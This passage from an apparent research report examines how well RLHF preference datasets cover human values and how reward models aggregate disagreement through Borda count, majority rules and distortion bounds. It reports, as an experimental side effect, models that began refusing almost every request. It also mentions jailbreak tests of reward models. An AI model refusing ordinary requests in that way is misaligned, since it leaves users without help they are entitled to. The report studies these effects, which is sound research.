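The simulated contributor in this experiment had perfectly consistent preferences and expressed them in thousands of choices, yet training on the ordinary samples barely made the model more traditional. Using 21 models hardly helped. Even secular-rational preferences, which the models already favoured, were easier to learn from answers written together, because a model needs some contrast between answers to learn what the contributor is choosing.

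Answers written together beat those from 21 models in 31 of 32 cases, across four values, four methods and two model sizes. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt. The gains varied a lot, and for secular-rational values the win rates with answers written together were only 54% to 70%.

The GRPO results are harder to compare. Some models trained on ordinary samples began refusing requests or saying "no" to almost everything, so the team often had to keep models trained on those samples closer to their starting point than models trained on the new answers. The DPO results in the table don't have this problem.

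The judge agreed with human labels on 85.8% of 120 test comparisons for tradition and 78.3% for survival. Its mistakes are less of a weakness here because the same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment measures whether a model can learn that judge's preferences, whether or not they match human ones.

None of the four methods fits a reward model to the choices, which is a bigger limitation for this report's question. The argument about the missing religious term probably applies to reward models too, since they learn from the same differences between answers, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. The judge also always picked the most extreme answer available, whereas most people in the survey were near the middle, so real contributors would send a weaker and more mixed signal.

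### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then collected choices from real people and released them as Community Alignment. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 contributors in the same five countries, and about 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. An earlier version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reported almost 200,000 comparisons, before a second round of recruitment aimed at under-represented groups.

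In the first turn of each conversation, contributors chose among three answers written together and one default answer. In later turns, all four answers were written together. Unlike InstructGPT's, the instructions asked contributors to rely only on their own opinions. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question instead of inferring it from similar questions.

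The contributors were still unusual. They earned $28 to $90 an hour through a data-labeling company, and all of them needed some English to read the task instructions. In India, 69% were men. Only 8% of the Americans had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The team built a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it on education and warns against treating it as fully representative.

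The shared prompts also left out some of the disagreements that matter most. A language model drafted them and was instructed to avoid subjects including politics, physical health, mental or emotional health, and civil rights. A message about grief might have been excluded. Contributors could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, family and politics, but then different people weren't judging the same answers.

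### Do answers written to order resemble real ones?

Asking a model for diverse values doesn't guarantee that its answers express values people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that diverse answers can include views that nobody in the relevant population supports, and that a model may respond to a demographic cue with stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues, when preparing the dataset, told the model not to open answers with phrases such as "As a X", presumably because the model tended to role-play.

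Some of the trained models' answers read like caricatures. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the smaller model trained with DPO for secular-rational values opened with "From a Scientific Standpoint" and dismissed the idea as a myth. Many secular people would prefer a calmer summary of the evidence.

A candidate answer that expresses a view nobody holds does little harm beyond taking up one of four places, because contributors can pass it over. A clumsy version of a widely held view could do more damage. Suppose 40% of contributors want a faith-based reply to a message about grief, but half of them find the one offered generic or patronising and pick the secular reply. The split in the data is then 20 to 80 instead of 40 to 60, and the gap between the two scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39 in favour of the secular reply. The reward model would learn that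 religious content is unpopular, when these contributors only disliked this example of it.

Labels can mislead in a similar way. The judge's definition of survival values combines a concern for economic security with an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance. Someone who picks the cheapest travel plan may care about economic security but reject the other two. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend training chatbots to satisfy every preference. A reward model that could register all of these values might well pick up social bias along with thrift.

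They also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. Ordinary samples miss two very broad dimensions, which is enough to prove that something is missing. But they would need to test many other kinds of disagreement to show that the remedy works for values in general, and so far they have only examples of answers that seem to vary in other ways.

Responses that people write themselves could provide an independent check on whether the candidate answers contain their values. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answers cover. It finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals their own belief. In projects where contributors write the prompts, someone who mentions their politics may therefore get a narrower set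 of answers to choose from.

Contributors could also express the missing values in their own words. In a pilot study of about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better answer when none of the candidates suited them. In Community Alignment, people explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A contributor could use the explanation to say that all four answers ignored God. However, a standard reward model learns only from the choice, not the explanation. People asked to write answers may also use a language model to do it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

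## How could one measure how much of human preference a dataset covers?

Zhang and colleagues could show that ordinary candidate answers left something out because they had chosen two value dimensions in advance and looked for those. Measuring how much a dataset leaves out in total is harder. Coverage is what the preference data can capture divided by everything it ought to capture, and there is no agreed figure for the denominator.

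### A share of what?

Preference data can cover people, issues, value differences and strength of feeling, and it can cover one well and another badly. If a perfect random sample of the world's adults compared only cover letters, the data would cover people very well but barely cover the issues they disagree about. If they compared answers about abortion that all took the same position, the data would cover the issue but not show how their values differ.

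A dataset can show how strongly people prefer an answer only if contributors can record it. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), contributors to PRISM rated each answer from 1 to 100, while those to Community Alignment only picked the best of four. Four answers make six pairs, and a single pick gives the preferred answer in only three of them. It doesn't show how the other three answers rank or how strongly the contributor preferred the winner. Ratings order all six pairs, except for ties, and show the size of each gap, although one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

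People are the easiest of these to count, because a census can do it once the developer has decided whose values the model should reflect. Issues have no fixed total, since people can always find something new to disagree about. Values may be even harder to count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, though 90% treated them as measurable, and that 91% named no particular group whose values they meant. Philosophers also disagree on the number of basic values. Monists think everything good is good because of one thing, such as happiness, while pluralists think that love, knowledge and justice are each good in their own right.

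Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF depends on the assumption that any preference can be quantified. A minority of economists think quantifying preferences is close to hopeless, because people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist, except as a convenient way to describe habits, norms and duties. If they are right, there may be no total set of preferences against which to measure a dataset's coverage.

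### Counting people by group

Researchers usually count annotators by age, sex, ethnicity or country instead of measuring coverage of values directly. These counts are a good measure of coverage only if such characteristics strongly predict people's judgements. Researchers have tested whether they do, using datasets in which several people judged the same texts.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten datasets of people's judgements on matters like toxicity, politeness and irony. It separated the variation due to the text (some comments offend nearly everyone) from the variation due to who was judging. The judges' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, and the highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Between 25% and 70% of the variation was explained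 by neither the text nor the recorded characteristics. The same kind of analysis explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so personal characteristics can predict some choices much better than they predict these judgements.

A real difference between groups can explain very little of the variation in ratings. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Compared with white participants, Black participants gave ratings about 0.29 points higher and Hispanic participants about 0.30 points lower. Both groups' ratings differed from the rest by more than chance. Yet when Hu and Collier analysed the same ratings, all the recorded characteristics together explained 2.9% of the variation.

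The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two answers. If 60% of one group and 50% of another equally large group prefer answer A, group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in individual choices (0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.01). Even if the shares are 70% and 30%, it explains only 16%.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the Reddit ratings and a collection of hate speech judgements. After adjusting for some individuals' harsher ratings overall, it found no clear effect of any single demographic characteristic or attitude in either dataset. The remaining effects came mostly from features of the texts, with a few from combinations of reader and text. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings much more than younger people's. Older contributors may therefore add very little to a dataset if no candidate answer contains such words.

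*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model that outputs scores, much as a reward model does, could predict the individual judgements of 2,614 people across five datasets. Adding a judge's age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little when the model had already seen other judgements by that person, but adding an ID number helped far more. For people the model had never seen, adding demographics to the text made essentially no difference. The earlier gains came mainly from judges with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them much as an ID number would.

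Demographics do affect preferences, though these studies could suggest otherwise. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. (All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants.) A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One chatbot from the French company Mistral came second among British people under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 and over, so a pool without older people would get its ranking wrong.

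Headcounts help detect sampling bias, which is about averages, but they are a poor measure of how many different values a dataset contains. The evidence for this is limited, because most of it concerns offensive or impolite text rather than chatbot answers, and some of the unexplained variation must come from careless clicking.

### Checking the data against a list of values

A developer could instead start with one of the lists of values that social scientists have made and look for each value in the data. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten, including security, tradition and benevolence, and a later version has 19. Smart and colleagues note that some alignment papers borrow from Schwartz. The World Values Survey's map reduces its many questions to two dimensions. An advantage of these lists is that researchers made them to compare people, not chatbots. But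 they differ so much in length that the same dataset could seem to cover nearly everything on one list and miss much of another.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measure of coverage depends on the choices behind it. The researchers wanted to train models on one value at a time, starting with 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. For each of 334,610 English comparisons from six public preference datasets, a language model judged which answer, if either, better followed each value. The researchers required 4,000 comparisons per value and used each comparison only once. They met that quota for 49 values and dropped the other 17.

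That could be read as 74% coverage, but the figure would rise with a lower quota and fall with a higher one. The team chose 4,000 as a compromise between including more values and having more data for each. The 275,377 relevant comparisons exceeded the 264,000 needed for all 66 values, but they were spread unevenly, with too few for some values. The list also describes good conduct for an AI system, so it includes entries that few people would count among their own deepest values, such as fixing only the piece of code the user asked about.

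Counting the entries in a list of values is also a poor way to measure how much there is to cover, because their wording is a poor guide to which ones are distinct. The same team measured how training a model on one value changed its behaviour on the others. Similarity between the written definitions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between what happened inside the model when it applied each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. Entries that read alike may therefore have quite different effects in training, and entries that read differently may overlap.

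Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, applied a list directly to preference data. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and related fields for papers on human values and sorted what they found into seven groups. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF by hand and used the labels to train a small language model, which classified the rest of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. When people checked 500 of its labels, 84% were right. These are some of the results:

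| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Answers by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Justice and rights had the smallest share in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, 1.76% is still about 3,000 conversations, which may be enough to learn something from. In WebGPT, 0.04% is about eight, and a classifier that is wrong in one case out of six can't reliably measure a share that small.

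The HH-RLHF labels for chosen and rejected answers are almost identical, which is a serious problem if they are supposed to show what contributors valued. A reward model learns from the difference between the two answers, and these labels show almost no difference. The likely reason is that both versions contain the same conversation up to the final reply, so the label mostly reflects the topic. For example, a question about which branch of the US military is largest is labeled wisdom and knowledge, while an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a slave and the chatbot asks if the user is sure is labeled justice and rights. *Value Imprint* is better understood as an audit of which issues come up. It found that people asking WebGPT questions almost never raised rights, but it can't show which side contributors took when someone did.

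### Finding the differences without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that starts from the differences between answers and does not need a list of values.

1. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
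2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from a few building blocks, or features. It has 32 features for each dataset and may use only about four for a typical pair. This forces each feature to capture something that keeps recurring, such as one answer having emojis and the other not.
3. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart. To check the description, a further model uses it to judge 300 other pairs. The team discards the feature if these judgements don't match its actual values.
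4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects people's choices:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, z is positive when the first answer has more of the feature and negative when the second does, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen when the answers are equally long. The team converts β into a change in win rate, which is how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature than when its rival does.

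The first three steps find the ways the candidate answers differ, without using anyone's choices. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences, since a choice between answers can reveal only preferences about how they differ. The regression then finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict what people chose. For example, if every answer about grief is secular, preferences about religious comfort are not measurable. If some answers are religious and contributors pick them exactly half the time, the preference is measurable, but the contributors as a whole have expressed none.

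A developer can check what a dataset could measure by comparing its answers before paying anyone to judge them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave contributors the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the topic, while Community Alignment's differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

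### What people expressed in seven datasets

The team analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. Contributors nearly everywhere preferred direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences varied from one dataset to the next:

| Dataset | The answer ... | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
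| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | hedges or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
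| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

The datasets conflict most sharply over unethical requests. In the Chatbot Arena pairs, Movva and colleagues found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests and voters choosing the other answer, which was often unsafe. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to prefer the refusal. Developers often mix such datasets in the hope of broader feedback, but the votes on these requests would conflict, and whether the reward model favored refusals would depend on how much of each dataset went into the mix.

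The team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and other results barely changed.

The two projects had different contributors, prompts, answers and instructions, so the conflict between them doesn't prove that the public is divided over whether chatbots should help with crimes. Someone who visits a voting site to see what they can get a chatbot to do will be annoyed by a refusal, but might still want the same chatbot to refuse a stranger.

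### Measuring traits chosen in advance

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a toolkit that usually starts from a list of traits, such as being more confident, more polite or more verbose. Users can add their own traits or have a language model suggest some. For each pair, an AI judge decides which answer has more of the trait, and the toolkit compares its decisions with people's choices. The main result is a number between −1 and 1:

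strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. The other term, κ, measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if people always chose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they did so half the time, and −1 if they never did.

On general Chatbot Arena votes, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, and conciseness −0.09. Refusing to answer had a strength of −0.05, which is consistent with the 31-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found, although it looks much smaller. A 31-point gap corresponds to a κ of about −0.31, and if refusals distinguish 16% of pairs, the strength is −0.31 × 0.16 ≈ −0.05. The teams used different samples of votes, so the exact match is partly luck.

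Strength therefore measures how much a trait matters across a whole dataset, so a trait that matters a great deal when it comes up, but rarely comes up, can score close to zero. If a religious conviction is relevant to one pair in every 1,000 and always determines the choice in those pairs, its strength is 0.001.

### What the audits miss

Rare values are also hard to find with the method of Movva and colleagues. It uses 32 features, about four of them per pair, so the average feature appears in about one pair in eight. A value that matters in one pair in 1,000 is unlikely to get its own feature. Findeis and colleagues could test for that value if someone added it to their list of traits, but they acknowledge that no list can be complete, because the number of possible traits is infinite.

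Neither method can detect the preferences of people who never contributed, since both work only with the comparisons in the dataset. Both report averages, so a result of zero could mean that contributors don't care or that they are evenly split. Community Alignment has enough judgements per person to estimate individual preferences in some cases. Its contributors strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. With fewer judgements, it is hard to tell a real difference from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied hate speech labels from three people per post, points out that a two-to-one split might mean that one person misread the post.

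The data also lacks the reasons behind people's choices. In Community Alignment, answers that favour environmentalism have low win rates, even though about 75% of contributors place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that contributors rejected these answers because the chatbot kept bringing up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the question. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to answers about sustainability when a user has asked about it.

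Some contributors wrote down the reasons for their choices. In 60.4% of the comparisons that Movva and colleagues checked, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair. Features picked at random matched 33.3% of the time, so the method does better than chance, but many explanations matched none of the active features.

The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in two sets of written comments. In HelpSteer2, where people explained why they chose one answer over another, 0.7% of comments mentioned fairness and 2.5% mentioned safety. When PRISM's participants wrote about AI in general, 11.5% mentioned fairness and 10.7% mentioned safety. The HelpSteer2 comparisons may not have raised these concerns, or people may hold them as principles but forget them when comparing specific answers.

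A tally of stated values can count people as agreeing when they mean different things by the same word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, found that almost everyone wants truthfulness but that people have very different ideas about what makes something true. One person may trust official sources and another may trust scripture.

### Why accuracy on held-out choices is the wrong test

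Developers usually report how well a reward model predicts choices that they held back from training. This checks that the model has learned from its data and not just memorised it. But the held-out choices are normally a random slice of the same dataset, so they have the same gaps. If no Hindi speakers contributed, a reward model could predict every held-out choice correctly without having learned anything about their preferences. The same is true of preferences about religious answers if no candidate answer mentioned God.

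Better coverage can lower a reward model's held-out accuracy. If 85% of a pool of programmers prefer the same answer in a typical pair, the best possible reward model predicts 85% of their choices. If the developer adds people with other tastes and the typical split becomes 70 to 30, the best possible accuracy falls to 70%, although the data now contain more of the population's preferences. A developer who chose between the two pools by held-out accuracy would choose the one with only programmers.

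High accuracy can also come mainly from easy cases. *CoPL* (2025) reports tests on a dataset with two artificial groups of users whose tastes differ. A single reward model trained on both groups was right 74.5% of the time when the groups agreed and 49.9% of the time when they disagreed, which is about chance. In a test with nine agreed pairs for every disputed one, the model would score about 72% overall, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell that it fails on the disputed pairs.

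Testing a reward model on people who supplied none of its training data is an improvement, but a smaller one than it appears. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and predicted the choices of 278 others with 64% accuracy. Both groups were recruited the same way, so neither includes people who would never join a survey panel. The 64% accuracy isn't proof of poor coverage either, because honest disagreement and careless clicking both lower accuracy.

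A tougher test leaves out an entire group, such as everyone over 55, and measures how much worse the reward model predicts that group's choices. OpenAI ran a mild version of this test with groups of InstructGPT's labelers. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the missing group has preferences not found in the other groups' data, but a small drop is harder to interpret because errors on contested pairs may barely change the average when most pairs are everyday ones.

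*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gets around this by also testing on the pairs where a country's contributors disagree with a general-purpose reward model. It covers seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, but leaves out several others because too few of their people took part. So the test isn't available for the countries whose coverage is most in doubt. Some researchers avoid the shortage by simulating people. One experiment in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used eight existing reward models as the "users" and left them out one at a time. That can show whether a method adapts to unfamiliar scores, but not whether a dataset covers unfamiliar people.

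Developers could learn more by inviting a small random sample of people from outside the pool to write some of the prompts and answers. If 1.5% of the population holds a particular conviction, a sample of 200 has about a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it (1 − 0.985^200). The developers could then check whether the existing data contain any comparison whose result that conviction would have changed.

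## What does a single score do with people who disagree?

Suppose a developer recruits a truly random sample of the population and collects candidate answers that express every value anyone holds. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score that is the same for everybody. That is no problem where people agree, but training has to settle their disagreements, and the usual method does so with a voting rule that the developer may never have thought about.

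### What one number leaves out

Say 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a message about grief and 40% prefer a religious one. The modest gap of 0.41 between the two scores still carries a trace of the 40%, but the last stage of training can wipe that trace out. In an idealised case that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe, the trained chatbot gives each answer a probability that follows

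new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and k sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to write either reply, k = 1 makes it write the secular one 60% of the time. With k = 5 the figure is 88%, and with k = 10 it is 98%.

Different people can lose out on different matters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. Hardly anyone is in the majority on everything. If 70% of people share the majority taste on each of ten unrelated matters, only about 3% share it on all ten (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). A chatbot that always follows the majority will therefore give nearly everyone something they dislike.

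A single score also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants takes 1 point from 80% of students and gives 20 points to the rest. The average gain is 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but students would vote against it 80 to 20. A perfectly representative sample would give the same result if most students don't need the grants.

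Ignoring how strongly people feel also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that counted intensity would give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

Nearly equal scores can also reflect either disagreement or indifference. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, so the two answers get nearly equal scores and neither user is satisfied. Two users who don't care about formality would produce similar scores but would be happy with either answer.

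Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish indifferent people from an evenly split group, but that two can, under fairly mild conditions. Suppose each person sees two similar pairs of answers, each with one formal and one casual answer. People with firm tastes will pick the same style both times, while indifferent people, who choose at random, will switch about half the time. The developer can see this difference only if the data link each choice to a contributor, which is another reason for the contributor IDs that Kirk and colleagues recommend.

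Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose a method that doesn't need IDs. People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, so their response times are a clue to the strength of their preferences. They prove that, under a standard psychological model of decision-making, choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference even if each person chooses only once. The method assumes that everyone needs the same strength of evidence before deciding. It worked on simulated data and on an existing study of choices over time, but the standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can apply it to them yet.

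### An election by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the contributor's identity or income. They proved that when choices depend on hidden context, ordinary reward learning, which fits the Bradley-Terry formula, ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers.

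The winner of a Borda count can lose a straight vote. For example, if 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though 55% of people prefer A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
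| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A beats B and C head to head, but B has the highest average vote share, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A and C about 0.99 below A. The formula then predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Collecting more data won't fix this, because no set of three scores can match all three votes.

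B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics think it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. In one respect, then, a single score treats minorities better than a majority vote would, because an answer's score falls when 45% of people rank it last.

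The winner also depends on which other answers people see. If developers draw the candidate answers for each comparison at random, B scores above A only when C makes up more than a tenth of the draws. Below that share, A scores higher, even though nobody has changed their mind. Language models make this worse by writing many near-copies of the same answer. Ten paraphrases of C would help B just as ten separate bad answers would. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

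Even routine data cleaning can change the result. Many developers collect several judgements of each pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, A would now come first, so the same people making the same choices would get a different chatbot.

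Contributors can also gain by lying. If the 55% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win. Casual volunteers are unlikely to coordinate like this, but people with a stake in the result might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategy-proof method. This rule follows the preferences of one person drawn at random, so nobody gains by misreporting.

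Sometimes the majority has no consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every answer has an average win rate of one half, so the reward model scores them all equally, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of contributors grows, but that can't be true for a short list of answers. With three answers and purely random rankings, the chance levels off at about 9%. Cycles are much more likely among the enormous number of answers a chatbot can write, and recruiting more people won't remove them.

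The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score answers by features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model, if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features, can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This happens when the same weights also have to fit many other comparisons that push them in the opposite direction. The proof constructs one such case, so it doesn't show how common they are.

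### An impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to prove that a single reward model can't serve groups with different preferences. For each group, they compare the chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices with the best chatbot for that group alone, and measure how much reward the group loses. Their bound has the form

loss ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η)

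where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups. The proof assumes that ε is positive, that each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Raising a group's share from 5% to 20% only lowers 1 − η from 0.95 to 0.80, so better sampling reduces this minimum loss slightly.

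This "impossibility" is less damaging than it sounds, because any chatbot that treats everyone alike will serve a distinctive group less well than one built for that group alone. How unequally the losses fall is more important. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate contributors from two groups with different tastes. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

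| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority happens between 1:1 and 2:1. This makes sense if the groups often prefer opposite answers, because even a modest majority then decides which answer scores higher. At 10:1, the model is less accurate for the minority than a coin toss. Overall accuracy would hide this, because on test data with the same 10:1 mix it would be about 69%, almost the same as with equal groups.

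### How much average welfare can go missing?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examined whether a single score serves people well on average, even if minorities lose out. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and that someone who values A at u_A and B at u_B picks A with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 99% when β is 5.

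Distortion is the highest average value any chatbot could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained chatbot does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many people take part. For β = 1 this is 1.08, a loss of at most 8%. For β = 5 it is 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the value that was available.

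The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. People choose almost at random when they barely care and more consistently the more they care, so their errors indicate how strong their preferences are. When everyone reliably picks the answer they like better, however slightly, that information disappears.

The proof uses a small group with strong feelings. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.1. Votes between any two answers then split almost exactly 50/50, whether or not A is one of them. A has an average value of 0.20 and every other answer has 0.08, but the votes are nearly the same for every answer, so a method can find A only by luck.

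Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training does not penalize the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly double the unavoidable amount, and at most of order β². With the usual penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. That result assumes people compared answers very different from those the chatbot tends to write, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Until someone settles this, developers have a good reason to collect comparisons of answers their own chatbot would give.

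Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use a score, achieves the best possible guarantee for average welfare. It trains the chatbot to win at least half the vote in a head-to-head contest with any alternative. When preferences form a cycle like the one above, the chatbot gives each of the three answers a third of the time. In the Borda example it always gives A, which 45% of people rank last, so a good guarantee for average welfare does not protect a large minority.

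These are all worst cases for hypothetical populations. They limit what a developer can promise, but the loss in a real chatbot could be much smaller.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. One version of their method gives each answer an average and a variance, and another gives a probability for each of several score levels. An answer that some people love and others hate would get a wider spread than one that everyone finds mediocre.

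They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some contributors picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which instruction applied. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time.

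The two new models did worse when the team ranked answers by average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. They did better only when the team ranked answers by the pessimistic end of the distribution, the score below which the model puts only a 1% chance. The rates then fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy at picking helpful answers dropped by about two points compared with the ordinary model. So most of the benefit came from using the spread of scores cautiously.

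Such caution gives whoever dislikes an answer most something close to a veto. That is welcome when the answer helps someone commit a crime, but on a religious or political question it could penalise every answer that takes a position. The spread also shows only that people disagree, not who they are, so it can't help a chatbot give each of them a suitable answer.

### One reward model for each group

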